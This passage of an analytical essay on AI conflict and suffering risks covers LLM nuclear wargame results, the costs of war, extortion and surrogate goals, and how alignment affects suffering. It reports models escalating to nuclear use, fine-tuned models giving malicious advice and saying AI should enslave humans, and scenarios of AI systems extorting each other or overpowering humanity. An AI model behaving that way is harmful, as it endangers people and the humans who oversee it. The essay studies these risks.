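High credibility didn't prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This resembles the commitment problem, in which a party attacks because it expects to be worse off later, but Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

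Models look more restrained when they give advice on a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to variants of 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using them most often, at 1.9%. A model that chose nuclear use at that rate on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26% of games. Repeated opportunities therefore explain only part of the difference from Payne's results. The two experiments also used different models, and Payne's models faced an opponent that could keep escalating.

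These results count against assuming that current models compromise by default, but they are very weak evidence about far more capable systems. The models were playing assigned roles with nothing at stake, and they couldn't inspect one another or build a joint successor. Their answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

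### What a war costs

Some of the losses in a war can only remove good that would otherwise have existed, while others add something bad.

| Loss | How it happens | How low it can take the value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Resources burned | The fighting uses up energy, fuel and machines | To zero |
| Resources tied up in arms | The parties maintain weapons and defences | To zero |
| Settled places destroyed | Attacks end lives and projects that would have gone well | To zero |
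| A worse winner | The winner uses the resources badly | Below zero, if it creates suffering |
| Suffering along the way | The war injures, traps or exploits conscious beings | Below zero |

If a war painlessly destroys a place that would have held 100 units of good and nothing bad, Ana and Ben both count a loss of 100, even though they weigh suffering differently. They disagree if the place would also have contained some suffering, as the flawed paradise does.

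Preparing for war may use up more resources than fighting one. Two systems that each permanently devote 10% of their resources to defence lose more than they would in a single war that destroyed 5%. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense even if neither system attacks, because both would prefer to disarm together.

The amount of suffering may depend on how capable the systems are. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, considers a misaligned superintelligence that fights humanity and wins. A very strong one might win within hours or days, while a weaker one would fight longer with cruder methods. The weaker one might then keep humans as labour or use them for other purposes, much as humans use farm animals for things they can't yet make another way.

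The post is about a war against humans, and its argument about speed doesn't fully apply to wars between AI systems. The length of a war depends on relative strength as well as absolute capability, so two extremely capable systems might fight for a long time if they were evenly matched. The argument about exploitation applies better, since a more capable system has less need to use conscious beings as tools. The post also raises an objection to its own practical advice, which is that a weak system that rebels and fails could warn humanity in time to prevent something worse.

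### How much of the future could a war destroy?

There seem to be no published estimates of the share of the long-term future that wars between AI systems would destroy. Researchers are cautious about giving numbers even for wars between humans. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break down how smaller wars could lead to catastrophe, but they judge only whether AI would raise or lower each factor, not by how much.

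The expected loss from an early war that decides who controls the future may be much smaller than the total value at stake. Suppose AI system A would turn all the available resources into 1,000 units of good, and system B would turn them into nothing of value. Splitting the resources equally would produce 500 units. A war with even odds would also produce 500 on average (1,000 if A won and nothing if B won), minus whatever the fighting destroyed. The larger danger is that war favours the worse side. If B's chance of winning were 60%, the average would fall to 400.

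Kempkey and colleagues suggest that smaller wars could destroy value by pushing people to deploy AI systems before they are safe, but call this pathway highly conditional. An early war would destroy far more value if it wiped out both sides and left nobody able to settle space.

If wars recur, the loss depends mainly on how well the survivors recover. Suppose a war every thousand years destroys 10% of all resources, and the survivors rebuild steadily over the next century. The average loss over time is about 0.5%. If the damage is permanent, 20 such wars leave about 12% of the original resources.

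Distant civilizations have little reason to fight if defence is easier than attack in space, but each has a reason to strike first if attack is easier. Which is easier depends on technology that nobody has built. A one-kilogram projectile at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as a three-megaton bomb. If an attacker ten light years away launches one at 99% of the speed of light, it arrives about five weeks after the light from the launch. But a defender can spread out over many small habitats and keep them moving. An attacker that wants to capture resources instead of destroying them must also send machines that slow down on arrival, where the defender may have the energy of a whole star. A fleet bound for the Andromeda galaxy would travel for at least 2.5 million years, while its target went on developing.

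The main reason for optimism is that wars end and most resources survive them. If a civilization can use its resources for a billion years, a war that delays it by a thousand years loses about one millionth of the total value. The war's short duration also limits the suffering. Suppose the civilization would have produced 1,000 units of good over the billion years, but produces bad at the same rate during the war. The war creates 0.001 units of bad, which the person with a w of 100 counts as a loss of 0.1. To destroy much of the future's value on either view, a war has to do lasting damage, put a worse system in control, or create suffering far faster than peace would have created good.

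## Why executed threats can count for more than the resources they use

An executed threat can do much more damage than fighting that uses the same resources. A threatener picks a harm because the target finds it bad, and usually has no other use for it. In a war, much of the suffering is a side effect. An attacker who bombs a power station wants to cut the power, and gains nothing extra if more people are inside.

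In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are fairly hopeful about bargaining between groups with different values. For example, people with common-sense values could build their utopia in the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, settle the other galaxies. But threats could undermine this. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals being mistreated and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her some of his resources, which she would use for purposes he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or lets the animals suffer, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

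Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to withhold something he wants. According to a note in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, these threats seem less worrying because Alice can generally get more leverage from the same resources by threatening a specific harm.

Threats therefore involve suffering mainly when somebody cares about suffering. If Bob only wanted to fill space with steel cubes, Alice would threaten to melt the cubes and would have no reason to threaten the animals. A reader commenting on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a blog post about the ethics of the far future, applied this to whole civilizations. Extreme suffering is useless for extortion if no powerful group cares about pleasure or pain, but if a powerful group wants to fill space with happiness, its rivals have a reason to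 threaten torture. The futures with the most deliberately created happiness may therefore also have the most deliberately created suffering.

Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme suffering would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Alice has some reason to prefer threats, because a successful promise obliges her to deliver something, while a successful threat may use almost none of her resources. But promises are carried out when bargaining succeeds and threats when it fails, so if bargaining mostly succeeds, promises could create more good than threats create bad.

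A threat can also cause suffering when the target mainly cares about something else. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want. Another system trying to extort it might threaten to do whatever most effectively violates those wants, such as killing people. An AI system that faithfully serves humane people could thus give extorters a reason to threaten suffering, which a system whose goal is to make steel cubes would not.

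### Three ways for bads to outweigh goods

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that executed threats could remove most of the value of the future even if they used only a small share of its resources. This requires bads to outweigh goods in some way, and they mention three possibilities.

One reason is a moral view that gives suffering extra weight, such as Ben's, with its w of 50. Another is the factual possibility that bad outcomes take fewer resources to create than good ones. If the resources for one happy life could produce ten lives, each as miserable as that one is happy, the ratio c would be 10. Even Ana, who weighs good and bad equally, would then count ten units lost for every unit of resources that went into misery.

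The remaining possibility is that there is a limit to how much value good things can add, but no limit to how much bad things can subtract. Suppose a civilization has 1,000 galaxies. Each galaxy full of good things adds one unit of value, up to a total of 10, and each galaxy full of bad things subtracts one unit, without limit. If executed threats fill 20 galaxies with bad things and the other 980 are full of good things, the good galaxies are worth 10 units and the bad ones −20, for a total of −10. The total is negative even though only 2% of the galaxies are bad and each subtracts no more than one of the first ten good galaxies adds.

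This result depends on adding up goods and bads separately. Subtracting the 20 bad galaxies from the 980 good ones before applying the ceiling would leave 960, and the future would still be worth the full 10 units. When goods and bads are added separately, the share of bad galaxies needed to cancel all the good also shrinks as the civilization grows. Ten bad galaxies are enough whether the civilization has 1,000 galaxies or 10,000, so the share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

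### How small a share is enough

Suppose that a future without executed threats would put all its resources to good use, and call its value 1. Now let executed threats take up a share t of the resources. The remaining resources produce 1 − t units of good. The threats produce c × t units of bad, and each of those takes w units of good to outweigh. Writing k for w × c, the value of the future is

value = (1 − t) − kt = 1 − t(1 + k)

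The value reaches zero when t = 1/(1 + k). Beyond that share, an empty universe would be better.

| k | Share of resources at which the value is zero | Value if threats use 1% | Value if threats use 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 99 | 1% | 0 | −9 |

A note in *Better Futures* makes the same calculation for threats that use 1% of all resources. If bads and goods weigh the same, even worst-case threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing, because 1 unit of weighted bad outweighs 0.99 units of good. If threats use a large enough share of resources, the loss is severe at any weight. At equal weights, threats that used 30% of resources would remove 60% of the future's value.

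All of this describes a future in which somebody does carry out threats. If the probability of that is p, and the future is otherwise worth 1, then

expected value = 1 − pt(1 + k)

Consider a 10% chance (p) that threats are executed using 1% of resources (t), where each unit used this way does 99 times as much harm as a unit used otherwise does good (k). The executed threats would cancel out all the value of the other resources, so a 10% chance of them lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.9. For a given k, only the product of p and t matters, so a 1% chance that threats use 10% of resources would lower the expected value by the same amount.

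The expected loss matters more for choosing what to work on than the point at which the future becomes worthless. The formula for importance uses this loss, pt(1 + k), which grows steadily as k rises and doesn't jump when the future's value falls below zero. With a p of 10%, a t of 1% and a cost ratio of 1, Ana's expected loss is 0.002 and Ben's is 0.051. Ben therefore has about 25 times as much reason as Ana to prevent the threats, even though he would still consider the threatened future worth having, at a value of 0.49.

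MacAskill's view would fall between these two. In draft work that tries to allow for uncertainty about ethics, he estimates that bads like suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. If bads and goods take the same resources to make, then on these weights threats would have to use between 9% and 20% of all resources to cancel the value of the future.

### Whether suffering is cheaper to make than happiness

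Shulman gives a reason to think the cost ratio is about 1, at least for people who care only about pleasure and pain. He imagines computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware designed to do the same for pain. A civilization that spread through the galaxy and built much of either would create far more pleasure or pain than all the animals on Earth experience. He treats the two as symmetrical, so by default he expects a unit of energy to produce as much pain as pleasure. For example, if pleasure requires memory, reflection or a connection to decision-making, so does pain.

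The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we might expect more ways to suffer than to feel good. Stimulating nerves can also easily cause horrific pain, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution would have favored connecting pain to injury. A nerve can detect pressure or heat at one spot, but no comparably simple sign shows that an animal's life is going well. Artificial minds wouldn't need to inherit this asymmetry.

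Gwern replied that Shulman's argument may work for minds cut off from the world, but not for minds that know the truth about the world and care about it. Satisfying such a mind requires putting the world in good order, and there are many more ways for the world to be in disorder than in order. Gloor's comparison of utopias and dystopias relies on a similar idea. Shulman's argument therefore works best for a hedonist. For anyone who thinks a good life requires real friends or real achievements, c is probably above 1, though nobody knows by how much.

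In a 2017 reply to Shulman, Knutsson doubts that the question has a clear meaning even for a hedonist. He compares it to asking whether a joule of energy could produce more fear or more pride. To answer that, we would need to know what counts as one unit of each. Philosophers have proposed the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. But hardware that produced as many of these small steps as possible might not suffer in a way that strikes us as severe, so it might not produce what matters.

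He also points out that Shulman's claim is about the total amount of pleasure and pain, not which can be more intense. The worst pain could be far more intense than the best pleasure even if both kinds of hardware yielded the same total. This matters to people who think that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering above some threshold. Finally, Shulman compares only running costs. Hardware that produces pain could be cheaper or easier to develop. Over billions of years development costs would hardly matter, but they could affect which threats an AI system can make early on.

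The dialogue *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* tries to make the units concrete with a simple learning agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 counts as neutral, a pleasure of 0.2 can offset a pain of 0.2. But the symmetry comes from choosing 0.5. If 0.8 were neutral, the agent's greatest possible pain would be four times its greatest possible pleasure. The rewards alone don't determine which neutral point is right.

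In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding asks what justifies starting from the assumption that pleasure and pain are symmetric. On tranquilism and similar views, pleasure has no positive value in itself that could match the disvalue of pain. Vinding adds that intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive and could remain useful to minds in a competitive future. This is a reason to expect suffering among minds shaped by competition, but we can infer little from it about how few resources someone would need to cause suffering deliberately to carry out a threat.

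A default of 1 seems reasonable for a hedonist, but mostly because nobody has a good argument for any other number. The symmetry also compares the worst possible use of resources with the best possible use. A threatener has a strong incentive to find the worst use, while the rest of civilization may not try as hard to find the best. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is about 5–10% of what it could be, leaving aside risks of mass suffering. At 10%, ordinary resources would produce only a tenth of the good they could. The same suffering would then be weighed against less good, so a worst-case threat would have an effective cost ratio of 10 even if Shulman is right, and Ana's break-even share would fall from 50% to about 9%.

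### Why anyone would carry out a threat

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by mistreating the animals and would lose something by doing it. If she is rational, perhaps she won't carry out the threat, and if Bob can predict this, he will always refuse. By this argument, p and t should both be close to zero.

Alice has a reason to commit in advance to carrying out her threat. Suppose she demands 10 units from Bob, and carrying out the threat would use 1 unit of her own resources. If Bob refuses with probability q, her expected gain from committing is 10 × (1 − q) − q. This is positive as long as q is below about 91%, so she would make the threat even if she expected to have to carry it out nine times out of ten.

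This simple model suggests that the threats to worry about are those that take few resources to execute. If executing the threat took 10 units of Alice's resources instead of 1, she would make it only if Bob was more likely to concede than refuse. The model also suggests that Bob would be safe if Alice knew he would refuse every time. He would need to be very consistent, and she would need to know it, because refusing 90% of the time would still leave him in great danger.

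She may not know it, and Bob may misjudge her too. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that a threatener may have private information about her costs, so a target could mistake a real commitment for a bluff. They could also make clashing commitments of the kind Clifton describes.

Targets could protect themselves by adopting a firm policy of refusing to give in, which deters any threatener who believes it. Baumann thinks such policies may be valuable but warns that they make threateners worse off, which gives threateners a reason to punish agents for adopting them. The punishment would fall on whatever those agents care about most.

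His preferred remedy is a surrogate goal. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. The target adopts an extra goal whose violation would do little harm, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the target takes threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats to kill, a threatener can threaten to make the sphere instead. The target may still give in, but if it refuses, the threatener makes a harmless sphere. A surrogate goal that worked perfectly would cut the loss from t(1 + k) to t, because the threat would still waste resources but would no longer create anything bad. If k is 99, that removes 99% of the loss.

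In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tried to get the agents to respond to both the same way. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other behaviour.

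The experiments covered only the target's side, and the fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now old. A real threatener would also have to believe that the agent cares as much about burned money as about its principal's interests. Baumann adds that a threatener who wants to make the largest possible threat may target the original goal as well as the surrogate.

**How large the threats would be.** The share t depends on k. To make Bob hand over 10 units, Alice only has to threaten something he considers worse than losing them. Suppose one unit of resources makes one unit of either good or bad. If Bob weighs good and bad equally, Alice has to threaten a little over 10 units of bad. If he weighs bad 99 times as heavily as good, about 0.1 units is enough. In both cases, carrying out the smallest threat that works would be about as bad for Bob as losing the 10 units. A target with a high k may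 therefore face smaller threats, which is a reason not to assume both a very high k and a large t without further argument.

Alice also has reasons to threaten more than the minimum. If Bob thinks there is only an even chance that she will go through with it, she has to threaten twice as much. She also may not know how much it takes to persuade him. Outsiders may see the result very differently from the target. Someone with a w of 99 would count the 10 units of suffering that Alice uses against an even-handed Bob as 990. For a suffering-focused observer, the worst targets may be those who care about suffering enough for threats to work, but so little that only an enormous amount of it will persuade them.

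Like a war, even a terrible executed threat may have little effect on the value of a very long future if it is brief by comparison. If a threatener devoted 1% of all resources to torture for a thousand years out of a billion, t would be one hundred-millionth, and with a k of 99 the loss would be a millionth of the future's value. For t to reach 1% overall, the threatener would have to keep using resources to inflict harm long after that harm had failed to change the target's mind. Both sides would then do better to agree to stop, so threats could last that long only if the threatener had bound itself so tightly that it couldn't accept such an agreement. Very capable AI systems might be able to do this, and might have a reason to, because a target that knows about an escape clause can wait for the threatener to use it. But this is a demanding condition, and a threatener that foresaw the consequences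 would want to avoid binding itself this way.

Considerations like these make a t of 1% look high, though not impossible. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no estimate of p or t in their discussion of threats, and they admit they have "not particularly dug into this issue". They say there is very little public writing on threats, partly because people hesitate to spread research when learning about the subject can make threats more likely. The lack of a published case for a high probability is therefore weaker evidence that the probability is low than it would be in most fields. But outsiders also can't give much credit to arguments they have never seen.

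This uncertainty can matter as much as the moral weight. Two people who agree on ethics, and both use a k of 99, can still disagree by a factor of 100 about how much threats will reduce the future's value. If one thinks the product of p and t is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 0.001%, the first expects a reduction of 10% and the second expects 0.1%.

### What extortion costs when nobody executes a threat

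If Bob gives in every time, no animals suffer, but he keeps losing resources to people who use them for things he considers worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and so may permanently lose resources to those who are more willing. If they gave up a quarter of their remaining resources seven times, they would have about 13% of what they started with. Most of the value of the future could be lost this way even if no threat were ever carried out.

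If good people would have used all the resources well but concede a share s of them to an extorter, the future's value in the formula falls from 1 to 1 − s, as long as the new owners do nothing good or bad with what they gain. This expression has no k because nobody has created anything bad. Ana and Ben would therefore count the same loss, even though they disagree about executed threats by a factor of about 25. Someone who cares only about suffering would count no loss unless the extorter used the resources cruelly. Baumann does warn that extortion could make malicious agents more powerful.

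People who give suffering a lot of weight are easier to extort, because threatening even a small amount of it is enough to make them concede. This gives them a stronger reason than others to adopt a policy of refusing threats. But if the policy fails to deter someone, the result is the suffering these people most wanted to avoid.

Strictly speaking, successful extortion isn't AI conflict, because the outcome is still on the Pareto frontier. The loss it causes is therefore a reason to work on conflict only if the same work makes threats less common or less effective. A surrogate goal wouldn't do that. Baumann wants it to leave threats exactly as attractive as before, so that threateners have no reason to punish its use.

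A law against threats could prevent both kinds of loss if someone could enforce it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether groups with very different values would agree to such a law, or whether it would last. Existing laws already cover many threats. According to a note in *Better Futures*, threatening a criminal act is often itself a crime, and most legal systems recognize that people can sign contracts under duress. But Bob can legally ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. No legal system has yet ruled out value-destroying threats in general, which, according to the note, suggests that it may be very hard to draw the line objectively. Legislators may also have had little reason to try, since few people today would torture millions of animals to win a negotiation.

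## The suffering-focused case for putting conflict near the top

People who give suffering a lot of weight still need an argument for working on AI conflict, because many other things could cause suffering in the far future. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the future suffering that people can expect and influence would occur in a small number of very bad outcomes.
2. Conflict between AI systems causes a large share of those outcomes.
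3. Alignment does not reliably remove that share.
4. Reducing conflict therefore ranks near the top.

The premises are mostly forecasts, so someone could care about nothing except suffering and still reject the conclusion.

### Whether the worst outcomes contain most of the suffering

DiGiovanni gives two conditions under which it makes sense to focus on worst cases. First, a fairly small set of factors that people today can influence must account for much of the suffering we should expect. Second, turning a worst-case future into a typical one must prevent many times more suffering than turning a typical future into one with no suffering.

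If future suffering has many unrelated causes, there may be no single event worth preventing. DiGiovanni compares this to mental illness. If most cases have no common root cause, someone who wants to improve mental health has to choose among treatments for many different illnesses. But factory farming is a precedent for a single cause having an enormous effect. Meat production has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and the number had risen to about 70 billion a year by 2020. DiGiovanni thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history.

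Gloor adds that wars, epidemics and famines may follow a power law, which would mean that a few huge disasters account for most of the deaths. If suffering in the far future follows the same pattern, the worst outcomes matter most. But the worst disasters, such as a great war and a great epidemic, can have different causes, so a power law alone doesn't show that a few factors explain the total.

There are two arguments that worst cases matter more than typical ones. The first is that future people may end ordinary suffering without our help, as they become richer and replace farmed meat with meat grown from cells. The second is that the future has far more room to get worse than to get better, since suffering today may exist on only one planet. DiGiovanni finds the first argument most convincing for futures in which alignment succeeds, so anyone who relies on it is giving alignment some credit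 for reducing suffering.

How much the worst outcomes matter also depends on how likely they are. Suppose a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering and a worst-case future contains 1,000. If one future in a hundred is a worst case, worst cases account for about 91% of the expected suffering. If only one in ten thousand is, they account for about 9%.

DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Nobody has direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents want things other than suffering. But in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala said that some people at the Foundational Research Institute, the predecessor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, once felt that extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction.

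The concession matters more to Ana, who weighs good and bad equally, than to someone who counts only suffering. Ana has to compare s-risks with extinction because extinction would remove all the good in the future. A painless extinction adds no suffering, so the other person can ignore extinction's higher probability and compare the worst futures with ordinary ones. In the example above, the worst futures contain most of the expected suffering if their probability is above about 0.1%.

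The premise seems plausible for anyone who expects civilization to settle space, because many galaxies could hold far more than a thousand times the suffering of one planet. But it supports working on any other cause of terrible futures just as well.

### How conflict compares with other sources

The main candidates, most of which DiGiovanni describes, differ in who would cause the suffering and why.

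| Source | How it would cause suffering | Precedent | Reason for optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computations | An AI uses minds that can suffer as workers or research subjects | Slavery, animal testing | Minds that don't suffer may do the work equally well |
| Malevolent or retributive actors | Someone powerful wants others to suffer | Cruel dictators, excessive punishments | Few agents have this aim, and others would resist them |
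| Near misses | An AI cares about minds, but an error in its goals leads it to create suffering | A training bug at OpenAI | Most errors don't turn a goal into its opposite |
| Neglect of wild animals | Nobody helps animals that live on other planets | Wild animals on Earth | There may be few animals beyond Earth |
| AI conflict | AI systems fight or carry out threats | Wars and sieges | Every party loses, so every party has a reason to avoid it |

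Conflict is especially worrying because it can cause suffering even when nobody wants suffering for its own sake. A threatener, unlike an indifferent AI, looks for whatever its target finds worst. The causes of war also apply to agents with almost any goals, so we have reason to worry about conflict between future AI systems even if we don't know what they will want.

Large computations are a candidate for a different reason. The suffering in them could continue indefinitely, because an AI that finds suffering workers useful has a reason to keep them for as long as it has work to do, whereas both sides in a war have a reason to stop. If such workers use 1% of all resources and suffer mildly, at an intensity of 1, while executed threats use 0.001% of resources and cause suffering at an intensity of 100, the workers account for ten times as much suffering as the threats.

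Someone who thinks only extreme suffering matters would reach the opposite ranking from the same numbers, because they would give the mild suffering no weight. Suffering-focused people can therefore disagree about conflict for moral reasons, even if they all deny that happiness can make up for agony.

It is also hard to know whether the workers would suffer. DiGiovanni notes that an indifferent AI may not bother to design minds that suffer less if doing so is difficult. If it is easy, this source of suffering becomes unlikely. A civilization might also run detailed simulations of how other intelligent species evolve, to avoid harmful encounters with them. These simulations might contain generations of suffering animals, and editing out the suffering could make the results less accurate.

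Wild animals could suffer on a vast scale even if humans do nothing. The Milky Way may have billions of planets that can sustain life, and future people might ignore any animals there, prefer to leave nature alone, or worry that interfering would make things worse. Gloor thinks this is less dangerous than suffering caused by space settlement, because the universe looks empty. Humans could also spread wildlife by making other planets habitable, which might repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history on each one.

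Early experiments suggest that developers could create hostile AI systems by accident, even in a world with no rival AI to fight. In work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models only to write insecure computer code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to half of their answers were misaligned. Woodruff found a milder version of the same effect after training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. On average, 15.9% of its answers to the same test questions were misaligned. Giving hostile answers is still very different from having a lasting wish to make others suffer.

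These sources also overlap. A spiteful AI might torture people because it wants to, or because its spite led to a war, so the same suffering could count under malice or conflict. Gloor suspects that a world of competing AI systems would contain especially many sentient subroutines, which are parts of a program that can feel. The systems would have to model one another and react quickly, which may require the kinds of processing that produce feelings. Preventing wars wouldn't solve this problem if the systems still had to watch each other closely.

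No one seems to have published probabilities that would put conflict ahead of the other sources. DiGiovanni lists conflict as one of three ways AI systems might come to create suffering on purpose, alongside near misses and training that selects for malice, but doesn't rank the three. Gloor's list of historical causes of mass suffering includes conflict, but also Darwinian competition, economic competition, hatred of outsiders, indifference and sadism.

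The way researchers came to the subject is another reason for caution. Gloor wrote in 2023 that he and others started working on s-risks because of how bad they would be, and then looked for the most likely and severe scenarios. He warned that this approach can lead to confirmation bias. It also tends to favour whichever scenario researchers have overestimated most. Conflict may well be among the largest sources of future suffering, but the evidence is too weak to show that it is the largest.

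### How alignment could reduce suffering or add to it

If alignment prevented most of this suffering as a side effect, there would be little reason to treat conflict as a separate priority. Alignment probably would prevent a lot of the suffering that comes from indifference. In Gloor's account, a superintelligent AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. An AI with compassionate goals might run fewer simulations, make them less detailed, or use slightly less efficient robots that are happy most of the time. Gloor thinks even a 5% chance that digital minds can suffer is enough to make this important. Alignment might also reduce conflict, which DiGiovanni thinks an unaligned AI could be especially willing to start.

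However, an aligned AI is only as compassionate as the people it serves. They might hate some group of outsiders, or give everyone, including the few sadists, a huge share of space to use as they like. They might also fix a definition of suffering in the AI's goals before they understand suffering well enough, and so leave out simple digital minds they would have cared about after more thought. An indifferent AI would ignore those minds too. But humans tend to value life and agency, so an AI that shares their values may create more such minds, for example as animals in simulated wildernesses or characters in sophisticated games.

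#### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong. In rare cases, the result could be much worse than if the AI had been indifferent to humans. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. If an AI's goal is to make steel cubes, changing the size of the cubes wouldn't give it a reason to care how anyone feels. But if developers teach an AI to recognise suffering and treat it as very important, a small error could make the AI try to increase suffering instead of reducing it.

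Something like this has happened on a small scale. DiGiovanni describes how OpenAI researchers once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce as much of that text as possible. An error could also be partial. An AI might aim to create huge numbers of happy minds but misunderstand happiness, and fill space with minds that suffer.

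Gloor expects the large majority of near misses to be no worse than an AI with an arbitrary goal. If so, whether alignment work reduces expected suffering depends on the rare exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future contains 10 units of suffering under an indifferent AI, 1 under an aligned AI, and 1,000 after a terrible near miss. Suppose also that some alignment work changes a tenth of all futures, which would otherwise have had an indifferent AI. If all of them get an aligned AI instead, the work prevents 0.9 units of expected suffering. If one in a thousand of them becomes a terrible near miss, it still prevents about 0.8 units. If one in a hundred does, the work adds about 0.1 units. The work breaks even at about one in 111.

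Some alignment researchers think this comparison assumes the wrong baseline. Developers already want AI systems to do what they intend, and will try the obvious methods whether or not anyone specialises in alignment. If those methods can give an AI roughly human-like goals but not the right ones, we are already heading for near misses, and more alignment work would mostly move us from there to success. Others reply that there is no clear point at which more accuracy stops being dangerous, because each step towards human values may also give the AI more interest in creating minds.

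Developers can reduce the danger by choosing methods that fail safely. Gloor recommends against trying to fully specify human values in early systems. He prefers systems that let people correct them, and systems with limited effects on the world that could prevent an arms race while people decide what to do next.

#### Aligned AI as a target for threats

Alignment can also make threats of suffering more useful to those who make them. In Baumann's example, an AI that faithfully serves humane people may give up resources to prevent suffering. Gloor points out that an aligned AI would never create the resulting dystopia itself, but that without an aligned AI there would be no reason for the threat. The threat also requires a rival that is willing to cause suffering.

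The most dangerous situation may therefore be one where some developers succeed at alignment and others fail. Suppose two powerful AI systems each independently have the same chance of being aligned with humane values. If that chance is 10%, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them is aligned. The chance of this mixed outcome rises to 50% when each system has a 50% chance of being aligned, then falls back to 18% when each has a 90% chance. Progress in alignment could thus make these threats more likely at first and less likely later.

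Developers copy one another's methods, so they would probably succeed or fail together more often than this, making a mixed outcome less likely. An aligned AI may also be better than the humans it protects at deterring threats or bargaining over them. If the alternative is two misaligned systems that both run suffering simulations, someone who wants to reduce suffering might prefer the mixed outcome despite the threats.

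### Whether the effects cancel out

Gloor thinks alignment work is probably positive on downside-focused views, but that its effects could vary widely. He expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if the people doing it pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. DiGiovanni is somewhat less favourable and thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks.

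By 2023, Gloor thought it was hard to say whether additional alignment work increases or decreases s-risks. AI companies would try to align their systems even if all researchers with altruistic motives stopped, so some of the good and bad effects would happen anyway. He also argued that the question matters less than it seems. If alignment has large effects in both directions, they partly cancel, and work aimed directly at the worst outcomes is likely to do more.

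Whether work on conflict ranks above work on alignment depends on how much suffering alignment work adds as well as how much it prevents. Suppose a year of work on conflict prevents 20 units of expected suffering, while a year of work on alignment prevents 50 units that would have come from indifference. If the alignment work also adds 35 units through near misses and threats, its net benefit is 15 and conflict ranks higher. If it adds only 10 units, its net benefit is 40, which makes it twice as valuable as work on conflict even to someone who cares only about suffering.

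A fair comparison also has to subtract the bad side effects that work on conflict can have. Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research concerns safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. Surrogate goals are one example. The group considers this an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict, but it also studies why an agent might refuse to take part, such as the worry that safer bargaining encourages the other side to demand more. In its 2025 review, the group said it had studied when efforts to promote these improvements might undermine them, and that many intuitive approaches to s-risks can have unintended consequences.

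Gloor's case for direct work applies to more than conflict. He suggests making it less likely that powerful AI systems have malevolent instincts or have little to lose. For example, an AI that wants only steel cubes may consider a human utopia just as bad as an empty universe, and so bargain recklessly to avoid either. If several AI systems gain power together, he also wants them to be more alike and better coordinated. These measures would all help prevent conflict, but preventing malevolence would also reduce cruelty by an AI with no rivals.

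The premise about alignment therefore seems reasonable if it claims only that alignment doesn't reliably prevent suffering from threats, and might increase it while only some systems are aligned. This doesn't mean that alignment does little about suffering in general. The argument gives a suffering-focused person reason to put conflict near the top of their priorities, but it doesn't settle whether conflict belongs above alignment.

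### Where suffering-focused groups put their effort

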